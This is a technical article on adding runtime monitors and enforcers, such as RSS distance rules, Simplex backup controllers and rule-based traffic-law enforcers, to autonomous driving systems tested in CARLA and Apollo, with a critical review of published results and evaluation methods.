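5. Look for the number of collisions. The success rate shows that about 29 routes went wrong, but not how many of those involved a crash. CARLA writes every infraction to a results file, so researchers can easily publish the count. *AutoAgent0* does this for the planner SparseDriveV2, which had 0.445 collisions per route on Fail2Drive, or about 89 over the 200 routes. Nobody could have worked that out from its driving score of 66.5.

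## Connecting a runtime enforcer to the simulated car

On Fail2Drive's changed routes, even the best learned model failed a quarter of the time. Developers can retrain such a model, or leave it unchanged and add a runtime enforcer. Adding one in CARLA takes only a few lines of code, because the client already handles every command before the car receives it. Ensuring that the enforcer has no more information or response time than it would have in a real car is harder.

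### Monitors and enforcers

A monitor checks a drive against a rule and reports when the car breaks it. An enforcer also changes the car's action. For example, if the gap to the car ahead is too short, a monitor logs the violation, while an enforcer applies the brakes.

A monitor is often enough to find faults. In *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA*, Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros attached one to an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. At every step, the monitor computed how many metres the gap was above or below the safe distance. With one set of controller settings, the car stopped too close at a traffic light and stayed too close for more than 300 steps, or 15 seconds. With another set, it was only slightly too close and quickly corrected the gap. The monitor never applied the brakes, so the cruise control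 alone produced these results.

An enforcer can suppress a command, delay it or insert one of its own. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that uses all three. A car starts at 10 m/s, 95 metres behind a car travelling at a steady 50 km/h, and must stay more than 10 metres behind it. The following car's faulty controller can issue a command once a second and accelerates too much, so without an enforcer the gap eventually falls below 10 metres.

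The enforcer in this example allows acceleration only when the gap is above 100 metres. It delays the first acceleration command from 1.0 to 1.29 seconds, when the gap has grown enough. At 5.22 seconds the gap drops below 100 metres again, and the enforcer inserts a command to hold the speed. It suppresses another acceleration command at 9 seconds and inserts a command to slow down at 10.67 seconds. Three of these four interventions fall between the controller's one-second ticks. An enforcer in a CARLA client can act only once per simulation step, but steps of 0.05 seconds keep the wait short.

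### Four places to intervene

The earliest place the enforcer can intervene is in the planner's settings, such as its target speed or minimum gap. Near a school, for example, the enforcer could cap the speed at 20 km/h and leave the rest to the planner. The car can then drive smoothly, because the planner takes the limit into account from the start. But safe settings don't guarantee a safe path, and many end-to-end models have no such settings to change.

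An enforcer can also check the proposed path by comparing where the car would be over the next few seconds with where a pedestrian is heading. This can prevent a collision that isn't yet apparent from the current steering command. *Safe and Protected* (Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer that intervenes at about this point in CARLA. When a gap is too short, it replaces the target speed and steering angle before the controller turns them into commands. A path check can't help if the car doesn't follow the path. Bench2Drive's default controller, for example, sometimes didn't follow the model's path, so an enforcer could have accepted a path that the car never drove.

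Checking the final steering, throttle and brake command avoids this problem. It catches errors from every earlier part of the system, including the controller, and it works with any driving model. But the enforcer can tell little about the plan from the command, and by the time the command looks dangerous, there may be no room left to stop. At 20 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs about 6 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 4 metres ahead, even braking at 8 m/s² won't prevent a collision, though slowing down before reaching the van might have.

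The last option is to switch to a backup controller, usually a simple one that stops the car. This works even if the driving system has frozen or keeps proposing unusable actions, because the backup doesn't depend on that system's output. The enforcer has to switch while the backup can still stop the car in time, and a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind.

### The loop in CARLA

With the enforcer on the final command, the client's loop looks roughly like this (apart from the CARLA and PCLA calls, the names are placeholders):

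```
enforcer = Enforcer(rules)        # create once, before the loop

for step in range(600):
    world.tick()
    readings = wait_for_sensors(step)
    proposed = agent.get_action()
    estimate = perceive(readings) # the enforcer's own perception
    final, reason = enforcer.check(estimate, proposed)
    ego.apply_control(final)
    log.write(step, world, estimate, proposed, final, reason, timings)
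```

The first line has to stay outside the loop if the enforcer uses information from earlier steps. Intel's *FAQ* for its enforcement library includes this warning because the library tracks how a situation develops over time.

Only one part of the program should command the car. If the agent also calls `apply_control`, or someone has left CARLA's autopilot on, the enforcer's command may have no effect. A quick check is to make the enforcer command full braking at every step. If the car still drives off, something else is controlling it.

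The log needs more than it did without an enforcer:

- The proposed action and the final action, even when they are the same. Without the proposal, nobody can work out later what the driving system would have done.
- The rule that changed the action and the values that triggered it, such as a gap of 31 metres where the rule required 38.
- The enforcer's estimate of its surroundings, next to the true positions from the simulator.
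- The computing time of the agent and of the enforcer, recorded separately.
- Whether the enforcer was active. Some switch themselves off in certain situations, for example during a lane change.
- The car's actual acceleration afterwards, because it may not achieve the braking that the enforcer requested.

The tester should also save the enforcer's version and parameters with each run.

### The RSS following distance

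The check in the middle of the loop needs a rule, and a common choice is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe driving that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. RSS defines when a situation is dangerous and what the car must then do. Intel's *Overview* describes the aim as a system that never issues a command that would lead to an accident.

The best-known part is the minimum gap to the car ahead. RSS assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. During its response time, the following car doesn't brake and may even be accelerating. It then brakes, perhaps only gently, until it stops. The gap must be long enough that the two cars still don't touch:

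d = max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v_f² / (2b₂))

Here vᵣ is the speed of the following car, v_f is the speed of the front car, ρ is the response time and a is the strongest acceleration during that time. The following car brakes at b₁ or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than b₂.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the following car takes 1 second to respond. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second, it covers 15 + 1 = 16 metres and reaches 17 m/s. Braking gently at 4 m/s², it then needs 17² / 8 ≈ 36.1 metres to stop. The front car, braking at its hardest rate of 8 m/s², stops in 15² / 16 ≈ 14.1 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 16 + 36.1 − 14.1 ≈ 38 metres, or about two and a half seconds of driving at 15 m/s.

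The prescribed 38 metres is a cautious distance, mostly because the rule assumes the following car brakes gently. If that car could be relied on to brake as hard as the car in front, at 8 m/s², 20 metres would be enough. If it could brake at only 3 m/s², it would need about 50 metres, and it could keep the prescribed distance and still crash.

Hoffmann and colleagues criticise RSS for treating these limits as fixed and for not accounting for perception faults. In CARLA, they simulated an electric car whose battery fault was about to trigger a protective shutdown as the car began to overtake. With standard RSS, the car moved into the adjacent lane anyway and braked only when the shutdown forced it to. Their version predicts how soon such a shutdown will come and adjusts the braking limits beforehand.

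When the gap is too short, RSS requires the car to brake at least gently until the situation is safe again. It also has a formula for the distance to cars alongside.

### RSS support in CARLA

CARLA's 0.9 releases include a two-part RSS integration, described for version 0.9.9 in CARLA's *RSS Sensor*. `RssSensor` checks the situation and works out the required response, and `RssRestrictor` changes the throttle, brake and steering command to produce that response. The sensor alone serves as a monitor, so a tester who wants an enforcer must add the restrictor. Both need a special build of CARLA, which was available only on Linux in version 0.9.9.

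The restrictor is fairly crude. The car's mass and brakes determine whether it brakes as hard as RSS requires, and if the car gets too close to something beside it, the restrictor only steers it back parallel to the lane. According to the documentation, debugging graphics should be turned off during automated tests because they can delay the response.

A more serious limitation is that version 0.9.9 of the simulator supplied the sensor with data on other vehicles and traffic lights but not pedestrians, so the enforcer would not have reacted to the pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The documentation listed adding pedestrians as a future improvement, and it is worth checking what a later version supplies before relying on the sensor in such a test.

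CARLA versions after the 0.9 line may not include the RSS integration. CARLA's *3rd Party Integrations*, in the documentation for the 0.9 line, still lists it. The release notes for version 0.10.0, reproduced in NewReleases' *carla-simulator/carla 0.10.0*, mention that RSS was removed from the documentation. The front page of the CARLA 1.0 documentation, which covers the current version on Unreal Engine 5.8, doesn't list it. The 0.9 line is therefore the safer choice for someone who wants the ready-made integration. The following-distance rule alone takes only a few lines of Python and should work with any version.

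### A verified enforcer on a simulated highway

An enforcer is much simpler than the model it checks, so engineers can sometimes prove properties of it. ABZ, a conference on formal methods, set such a task as its 2025 case study. *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, presents one solution, which runs in a simple highway simulator rather than CARLA. The driving agent chooses among five actions: go faster, go slower, do nothing, change lane to the left, or change lane to the right.

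The enforcer chooses "slower" whenever the gap is at or below the RSS distance. In some versions it also speeds the car up when the road ahead is clear and moves it into the lane on the right when that lane is free. The simulator reports the positions of the cars' centres, so the team had to subtract a car length to get the gap between bumpers. Without this correction, the enforcer would brake several metres too late.

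The team verified the rules with a model checker, a program that tests whether a property holds in every state a formal model can reach. For example, they proved that whenever the gap is no longer than the RSS distance, the next action is "slower". The proof covers only the rule, so it doesn't show that the enforcer receives the right gap or that slowing down will be enough to avoid a collision.

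The evidence on collisions came from simulation, where there were 210 crashes in 400 runs without an enforcer and 1 crash in 800 runs with one. Of the 210 crashes, 200 involved agents that the organisers had trained by rewarding collisions, so the contrast is less dramatic than it looks. On the multi-lane road, the ordinary agents crashed in 10 of 100 runs without the enforcer and in none of 100 with it.

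The one remaining crash happened because the enforcer lacked information. The simulator reported only the four nearest vehicles ahead, so the nearest car in the ego vehicle's lane appeared in the data only while the ego vehicle was overtaking another car. The enforcer made one decision per second and reacted too late. At two decisions per second, there were no crashes in the original 50 runs or in 50 more. The researchers credit the faster decisions, but the difference between one crash in 50 runs and none in 100 could easily be due to chance.

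The enforcer also changed about half of all decisions on the multi-lane road. With an extremely cautious version, which always kept the gap needed at top speed behind a stationary car, an ordinary agent covered only 80 metres in 100 seconds, compared with 970 metres without an enforcer.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex design uses a backup controller more systematically. It pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler, verified one, and switches to the simpler one when the car approaches an unsafe state. The switch must happen while the simpler controller still has a safe action, and each of its safe actions must lead to a state where it has another. If the car starts in such a state, it can always fall back on the simpler controller.

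A verified braking controller is useful only if something triggers it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Perception Simplex, an extension that adds a second obstacle detector to do this. The detector groups lidar points by their geometry and uses no machine learning. Its developers worked out the distance within which it is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height, and this distance is greater for taller obstacles.

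This distance sets a speed limit. Suppose the detector is certain to find an obstacle at 30 metres, the car takes half a second to respond and it brakes at 5 m/s². At 15 m/s, it covers 7.5 metres before braking and 22.5 metres while braking, so it needs the full 30 metres to stop. The guarantee doesn't apply at higher speeds. If the driving system misses an obstacle that the detector has found, the safety layer brakes to a full stop.

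The drawback is that Perception Simplex doesn't take lanes into account. It may brake hard for a car parked safely in the next lane.

### Synergistic Simplex

Bansal and colleagues reduce this needless braking by letting the two layers exchange information. When the driving system proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer can report the obstacle and request a new action. If the new action passes the check, the safety layer accepts it. Otherwise, it brakes.

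The safety layer also uses lane detection data from the driving system to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle but doesn't brake for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest.

Safety engineers normally forbid a safety layer from using the unverified model's outputs, because an error in the model could then disable the protection. Bansal and colleagues allow this only for outputs that neither feed into the model's obstacle detection nor depend on it. This excludes the output of any earlier processing step that feeds the obstacle detector, since a single fault there could cause errors in both layers. They prove that under this condition the system still protects against a failure of the obstacle detector alone.

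The protection is weaker if lane detection fails too. Suppose that a lane fault on its own leads to unsafe driving with probability f₁, a missed obstacle does so with probability f₂ when there is no safety layer, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer with probability f₃. If both detectors fail, the probability of unsafe driving is:

- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) for the driving system alone
- f₁ with Perception Simplex
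- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with Synergistic Simplex

Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, but that depends on the values used. With f₁ = 0.3, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the three results are 93%, 30% and 61.5%. Bansal and colleagues also argue that neither guarantee ever covered a double failure, and that a car with faulty lane detection is already at risk. That is fair, but it makes the chance of a double failure important. In their tests, TransFuser++ computed both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. A common fault could therefore corrupt both, even though the condition rules out one output depending on the other.

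The CARLA tests used a parked obstacle on an otherwise empty road in clear daylight. To imitate the model failing to detect the obstacle, the team recorded its actions on the empty road and replayed them with the obstacle in place. They ran each of three set-ups ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in the next lane, close to the car's lane.

| Set-up | In lane: runs with a collision | In lane: routes completed | Next lane: runs with a collision | Next lane: routes completed |
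|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| With Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With Synergistic Simplex (lane information only) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Both safety layers prevented every collision. Using lane information raised the number of completed routes in the second test from one to seven. Ten runs each is a small sample, but a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. On completed routes, the protected cars took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for TransFuser++ alone.

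The first test has zeros for completed routes because each run ended once the car had braked to a halt. They don't show whether the car could have driven round the obstacle afterwards or would have stayed there. The road was also empty, so there was no car behind that could have run into it.

TransFuser++ can't accept new constraints, so the team tested requesting a new proposal separately in nuPlan, a simulator for planners. The car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%) there, because the planner sometimes started changing lanes before the car came close enough to trigger the brakes. The two halves of the design have therefore never run together in one driving system.

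The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that any obstacle is stationary or moving away. It doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, although the safety layer might well stop the car in time.

### Integration errors that make an enforcer look too good

The easiest mistake is to give the enforcer information a real car wouldn't have. CARLA's RSS sensor uses the simulator's true positions, so an enforcer built on it could respond to a car hidden behind a truck before any real sensor could detect it. Testing this way is useful for debugging the rules, but it overstates how well the enforcer would protect a real car. Rerunning the same scenarios with positions estimated from the enforcer's sensor data shows how many of the prevented crashes depended on perfect perception.

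Pausing simulated time can hide the enforcer's delay as well as the driving system's. In the cruise-control tests by Zapridou and colleagues, the simulation was paused while the monitor did all its calculations, and the RSS formula used a response time of one 0.05-second step. With their settings, two cars at 15 m/s need a gap of about 29 metres. If the response took one second on the road, they would need 78 metres.

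Whether an enforcer is fast enough depends on how often the car makes decisions. The slowest configuration that Bombarda and colleagues tested added about 6 seconds of computing to a run with 200 decisions, or roughly 30 milliseconds per decision. That is negligible at two decisions per second but takes up more than half of a 50-millisecond step. If the enforcer has to wait for the agent, the delay that the tester puts back into the test should include the computing time of both. Teams can also run the software in real time on the hardware meant for the car. Gehrke, Brecht and colleagues (2025) set out to build a CARLA-based framework for this in *vEDGAR*.

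The third mistake is to let the enforcer rely on the driving model's perception. If the model misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is also missing from the object list the enforcer uses, so the enforcer approves the throttle command. A separate detector helps, but it may still share a lidar, a calibration file or a clock with the driving model.

Testers can check for this dependence by deleting the pedestrian from the driving model's object list, leaving the sensor data unchanged and running the crossing again. An enforcer with its own perception should still brake. To test for a shared sensor, they can remove the pedestrian's points from the lidar data before either detector receives them.

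## Writing the rules an enforcer applies

Even when an enforcer has its own sensors and enough time to act, someone has to write its rules. The RSS following distance is already a formula, but traffic laws are written in ordinary language for people. Before a program can check whether a car has run a red light, someone has to define running a red light in metres and seconds.

A research group at Singapore Management University has done this for China's traffic regulations. It has built several enforcers and tested them all on Baidu's Apollo system.

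### From a law to a formula

Article 38 of the regulations forbids vehicles to pass a red light, but lets them turn right if they don't hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, write this in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. They take the notation and the traffic-law formulas from the group's earlier work, *LawBreaker* (2022). Slightly simplified, the part for cars that aren't turning right is:

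□((light = red ∧ distance to stop line < 2 ∧ direction ≠ right) → ◇[0,3] (speed < 0.5))

The square means "at every moment", the arrow means "if, then", and the diamond means "at some point in the next 3 seconds". So whenever the light is red and the car is within 2 metres of the stop line, its speed must drop below 0.5 m/s within 3 seconds.

The researchers added the values of 2 metres and 3 seconds, which are not in the law, to make it less vague. Users can change these values, which affect what counts as a violation. For example, a car that crosses the line on red and stops in the middle of the junction within 3 seconds satisfies the formula.

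The part for right turns is odder because it requires what the law only permits. If no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is within 20 metres, a car turning right on red must be moving within two seconds. If a pedestrian is within 20 metres, neither part of the formula applies, so a different rule has to stop the car from turning into the pedestrian's path.

### How close the car is to breaking the law

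An enforcer needs a warning before the car breaks a rule, so the researchers calculate a number called robustness. It is positive while the car obeys the rule, shrinks as a violation gets closer, and is zero or negative once the car has broken the rule. For a speed limit, robustness is the limit minus the car's speed. Under China's 30 km/h limit in fog, a car driving at 26 km/h has a robustness of 4, and one driving at 33 km/h has a robustness of −3.

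The robustness is the lowest of the individual values for conditions joined by "and", and the highest for conditions joined by "or". An if-then rule works like an "or", because the car obeys it when the "if" part is false or the "then" part is true.

In the REDriver paper's example, a car approaches a junction as the light changes:

| Time | Light | Distance to stop line | Speed | Robustness so far |
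|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Green | 44.00 m | 7.01 m/s | 42.00 |
| 2 s | Yellow | 30.66 m | 6.13 m/s | 28.66 |
| 4 s | Yellow | 19.17 m | 5.44 m/s | 17.17 |
| 6 s | Yellow | 8.15 m | 5.09 m/s | 6.15 |
| 8 s | Red | −0.75 m | 3.89 m/s | 0 |

In the first four rows, the robustness is the distance minus 2 metres, because the rule can't apply until the car is that close to the line. At 8 seconds the car has crossed the line on red and is still moving, so it has broken the rule.

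The program stores the colour of the light as a number, and a light that is exactly red gives a value of 0. Because 0 is higher than the negative value for speed, the final value would be 0 even if the car were going twice as fast. Robustness therefore gives early warning of this violation but doesn't measure how serious it is.

### REDriver's small changes to the path

REDriver sits between Apollo's planner and its controller. It reads the planned path and Apollo's predictions for traffic and traffic lights, and calculates the robustness of the plan. If the robustness is at or below a chosen threshold, REDriver finds the earliest moment this happens. It then uses derivatives to work out which quantity under the car's control would raise the robustness most if changed, and changes that quantity in the plan.

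With a threshold of 10, the earliest such moment in the example is at 6 seconds, and the distance to the stop line has the most effect. REDriver moves the car's planned position at that moment back by 7.7 metres, which raises the robustness there from 6.15 to 13.85. The rest of the plan stays the same, so the car would still be past the line at 8 seconds, and this one repair doesn't prevent the violation. However, Apollo keeps updating its plan, which gives REDriver further chances to correct it.

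The team tested REDriver with Apollo 6.0 and 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator, using scenarios in which Apollo was known to break the law. REDriver could enforce seven of 14 laws and parts of laws, meaning that the car complied with each in more than half of the runs. The team attributes the failures on the other seven to the simulator. For instance, LGSVL did not respond to the command to switch on the fog lights.

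A more detailed study of the traffic-light law covered three junctions, with 100 runs for each of 13 thresholds. The table shows how many runs with Apollo 7.0 complied with the law.

| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, best threshold | REDriver, highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 81 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 24 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 39 |

The first two improvements are large, but they are little evidence that REDriver prevents dangerous driving, because Apollo failed at those junctions by hesitating at green lights and REDriver got it to drive on. At the T-junction, heavy traffic sometimes made Apollo issue a stop command, which takes priority over the planned path and cancelled the repair. The gain of 10 runs there could easily be luck. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six, and picking the best of 13 thresholds makes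 a chance gain more likely.

A high threshold makes REDriver repair paths that didn't need it. At a threshold of 1.0, it changed about half of all planned paths at the T-junction, compared with 8% to 9% at lower thresholds. The calculations take less than 2.5 milliseconds on average.

REDriver also depends on Apollo's predictions. If Apollo wrongly predicts that another car will stay out of the way, a path that leads to a crash can look lawful. *FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason REDriver prevented none of the collisions in a scenario where Apollo turned without yielding to a car going straight.

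### AgentSpec's collision rule

A simpler approach is to change how Apollo plans in certain situations. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2026) presents a language for writing rules that do this. They designed it mainly for software agents that run on language models, but also connected it to Apollo, which doesn't use a language model.

An AgentSpec rule has three main parts. The trigger is the event that makes the program evaluate the rule, such as the start of rain. The check lists the conditions that must be true for the rule to apply, and the enforce part lists what the program does if they are.

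In the collision rule, the trigger is any change in the state of the car or its surroundings. The program then checks whether a vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres. If it is, the program changes five of Apollo's planning settings:

- the following distance, to 10 metres
- the distance for yielding, to 15 metres
- the distance for overtaking, to 20 metres
- the stopping distance from obstacles, to 10 metres
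- the rate at which the car responds to obstacles, to 1

The rule doesn't apply the brakes itself. Apollo still plans the path, but with more cautious settings.

The check uses a fixed distance of 10 metres, whereas the RSS distance grows with speed. At 8 m/s, a car with a half-second delay could still stop behind a stationary vehicle 10 metres ahead by braking at about 5.3 m/s². At 14 m/s (50 km/h), it would have only 3 metres left after the delay, and no ordinary car could stop in that distance. The rule therefore suits slow city traffic better than faster roads.

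Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on the eight law-breaking scenarios used in FixDrive, and the car complied in 100% of runs. They don't name the simulator, but the FixDrive team had run the scenarios with Apollo 9.0 in Dreamview Plus, Apollo's own simulator.

### Rules written by language models

FixDrive uses a language model to write such rules. After a run in which Apollo breaks a law, the program uses robustness to find the moment of the violation and an earlier moment when Apollo was getting close to it. It gives GPT-4 Turbo a picture of each moment, the law and Apollo's current settings. The model then writes a rule that changes those settings. This takes around 10 minutes and costs about 8 cents per violation.

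The team generated 20 rules for each scenario and tested each rule in that scenario. Wang and colleagues later had another model, OpenAI's o1, write AgentSpec rules from the laws without showing it any of the risky scenarios.

| Scenario | Apollo alone: runs that complied | REDriver: runs that complied | GPT-4 Turbo: rules that worked | o1's rules prevented the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to yield to a car going straight | 0% | 0% | 30% | Yes |
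| Turns left into oncoming traffic | 0% | 0% | 50% | Yes |
| Enters a junction on yellow | 20% | 60% | 45% | No |
| Enters a junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% | No |
| Stops behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% | Yes |
| Exceeds 30 km/h in fog or rain | 0% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Approaches a jammed junction | 0% | 0% | 50% | Yes |
| Gets stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 15% | Yes |

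The o1 rules prevented the violation in five of the eight scenarios. In the other three, they either didn't specify the right behaviour at traffic lights or applied the 30 km/h limit only in the fast lane. GPT-4 Turbo got two of these three right every time, probably helped by the extra information about what had gone wrong. When Sun and colleagues replaced pictures of the scenes with text descriptions, the share of working rules fell in seven of the eight scenarios, for example from 100% to 15% for the red light.

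AgentSpec's results are 100% for rules that had already worked in these scenarios and 62.5% for rules that a model wrote and nobody had tried out. Wang and colleagues describe the first set as manually implemented, but they adopted those rules from FixDrive. The collision rule has the same check and the same five values as one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for FixDrive's first scenario. The two figures therefore don't show how rules written by people compare with rules written by a model.

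This makes the 100% much less impressive. The FixDrive team kept the rules that worked and discarded the others, so the remaining rules were bound to do well in the same scenarios. There were also only eight scenarios, which the researchers chose as known failures rather than at random. Even with a random sample of situations in which Apollo breaks the law, eight successes out of eight would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%.

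Success here also means only that the car obeyed the rule. FixDrive counts a collision as avoided if the car always stays more than 10 centimetres from other objects, so a very near miss passes. The o1 rule against collisions makes the car stop suddenly whenever it detects an obstacle within 5 metres. This passed both collision scenarios, but on a busy street the car behind might run into it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too simple and suggest adding good driving practice to the prompt.

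### Predicting violations from past runs

The meaning of REDriver's threshold depends on the rule, because robustness can be in metres for one rule and in metres per second for another. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) criticises REDriver for this and uses a probability instead. The ProbGuard system, first called Pro2Guard, learns from recorded runs how situations tend to develop.

ProbGuard sorts each moment of a run into one of a limited number of states, using yes-or-no conditions such as whether the light is red. It then counts how often each state follows another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

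Here is a made-up example with three states: a clear road, a car close ahead, and a collision.

| Current state | Next: clear | Next: close | Next: collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (200 recorded steps) | 180 (90%) | 20 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| Close (50 recorded steps) | 30 (60%) | 15 (30%) | 5 (10%) |

Suppose we want the probability of avoiding a collision for three steps. Over one step, it is 1 from the clear state and 0.9 from the close state. The longer probabilities build on these:

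- Two steps from clear: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99
- Two steps from close: 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87
- Three steps from clear: 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.87 = 0.978
- Three steps from close: 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.855

If the system intervenes whenever the probability of staying safe is below 0.9, it does nothing on a clear road and steps in when a car is close ahead. This example needs a time limit because the chain has no state for arriving safely, so without a limit the car would be certain to crash eventually.

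For laws with a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the chain. For instance, when a yellow light appears ahead, the car has 100 control cycles of 0.1 seconds each to stop, and running out of time counts as a violation.

The researchers tested ProbGuard on seven Apollo scenarios in Apollo's simulator, learning a separate chain from 30 runs of each. They measured how long before each violation ProbGuard gave its warning. Raising the threshold makes ProbGuard warn earlier, because it then requires a higher probability of staying safe.

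| Rule the car broke | ProbGuard, threshold 0.3 | ProbGuard, threshold 0.7 | REDriver, threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Red light (first scenario) | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 3.30 s |
| No collision (first scenario) | 0.34 s | 23.87 s | 0.77 s |
| Red light (second scenario) | 0.01 s | 15.15 s | 3.53 s |
| Red light (third scenario) | 6.22 s | 21.06 s | 8.04 s |
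| No collision (second scenario) | 12.57 s | 38.66 s | 1.71 s |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |

ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios, but the settings that gave the longest warnings raised too many false alarms to be useful. At a threshold of 0.7, it raised a false alarm in 100% of the safe cases tested, and at 0.5 it did so in 75%. Only the threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms. At that setting, ProbGuard waits until a violation is more than 70% likely, and three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. A warning of 0.01 seconds is too short to use because ProbGuard takes about 0.1 seconds to compute its prediction.

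ProbGuard is not clearly better than REDriver. With ProbGuard's threshold at 0.3 and REDriver's at 1.2, ProbGuard warned earlier in two scenarios, REDriver warned earlier in three, and they tied in two. The researchers don't report REDriver's false-alarm rate, which may well be high at that threshold. At lower thresholds, REDriver mostly gave much less advance warning.

The driving experiments also tested only the warning, and the team didn't measure whether an intervention would have prevented the violation. For driving, ProbGuard assigns zero probability to any change of state that didn't occur in the 30 recorded runs, so it can miss a danger that never came up in them. The researchers say that 30 is well below the 185 to 1,016 runs they would need for a formal guarantee on the predictions.

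### Vague laws and conflicting rules

Some laws are hard to turn into formulas. *LawBreaker* acknowledges that its notation can't express every Chinese traffic law and that some are ambiguous. Under one law, a flashing yellow light reminds road users to pay attention and to pass after confirming that it is safe. A program needs a definition of "safe", so the researchers chose one and let users adapt it, for example by adding a condition about pedestrians. This is sensible, but a car that passes the test has complied with only one interpretation of the law.

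Two reasonable rules can also conflict. In ProbGuard's version of the green-light law, a car must be moving within 10 seconds if nobody with priority is ahead. Its traffic-jam law requires the car to stop within 20 seconds if there is a jam and the junction is close. Both can apply at a green light in front of a jammed junction. Under a literal reading, the car could satisfy both by creeping forward every 10 seconds and stopping again, which legislators surely did not intend.

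When REDriver checks several laws together, it takes the lowest of their robustness values as the combined robustness, so REDriver works on the law that the car seems closest to breaking. That law may not be the most important one, especially when the values have different units. AgentSpec applies every rule whose conditions are met, with no order of priority, and Wang and colleagues don't discuss what happens if two rules conflict. If one rule sets the following distance to 10 metres and another sets it to 20, the distance used presumably depends on which rule the program applies last.

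The best evidence on combining rules comes from FixDrive. Sun and colleagues switched on all 22 of its rules at once in 269 of Apollo's standard city scenarios. The rules caused no new accidents and prevented one. This is encouraging, but the team didn't choose those scenarios to test conflicts between rules.

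## Measuring what an enforcer changes

Testers can measure what an enforcer changes by running the same driving system over the same routes with and without it. They need to compare the whole drive, because an enforcer that kept the car parked would do well if they counted only collisions.

### A fair comparison

The driving model has to be frozen, meaning that testers don't retrain or adjust it when they add the enforcer. The runs with and without the enforcer also need the same routes, traffic settings, seeds, sensors and simulator version, and the same faults if testers inject any. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, compares six set-ups under the same traffic and schedules of faulty commands, with 108 runs per set-up.

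In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a layer to a frozen copy of VAD. The layer adjusts VAD's planned path, checks the result against the predicted movements of other road users and brakes if necessary. On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97, or by 17%. The car also covered more of its routes (71.5% instead of 55.7%), which gave it more chances to hit something, so collisions per kilometre fell further, by about a third. With an enforcer that stops the car early, collisions per route can instead overstate the benefit, because the car never reaches the later hazards, so testers should report collisions both per route and per kilometre.

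CARLA runs vary even with matching seeds, so both set-ups need repeated runs. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2 from the same scenario and seed. With only one run per route, a difference like that could be mistaken for the effect of an enforcer.

Comparing results route by route also helps. Suppose an enforcer raises the number of successful routes by five. If it rescued five routes and spoiled none, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 6% of the time. If it rescued 20 and spoiled 15, the figure would be about half the time, and testers should examine the 15 spoiled routes.

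### Counting needless interventions

Collisions and completed routes don't show how often the enforcer interfered with a drive that was going well. To count this, somebody has to decide which interventions were necessary.

*CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts an intervention as necessary if it comes within 3 seconds before a violation in the corresponding run without the enforcer. The paper applies this test to the enforcer from *Argus* (2025), which takes over when the planned path looks dangerous and hands control back once the car is safe. With TCP as the driving model, 64% of Argus's interventions were necessary, and an intervention preceded 88% of the violations. The test becomes less reliable after the first intervention, because the two runs then differ and the car may meet dangers that never arose in the run without the enforcer. One remedy is to have the enforcer compute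 its decisions during that run without applying them.

Another option is to test the enforcer on drives in which nothing goes wrong, so that every intervention is a false alarm. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) used about six minutes of recorded city driving that contained no conflicts. The first version of its system raised nine false alarms and a revised version raised two. On eight minutes of motorway recordings, the first version raised 203 and the revised version 60. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the type of road is also reported.

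The size of each intervention also matters, because a slight reduction in acceleration and an emergency stop each count as one intervention. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) records the share of steps that the filter changed, the average size of the change, the jerk, and the share of steps that needed the emergency action. Testers should also report the enforcer's computing time and whether the simulator waited for it.

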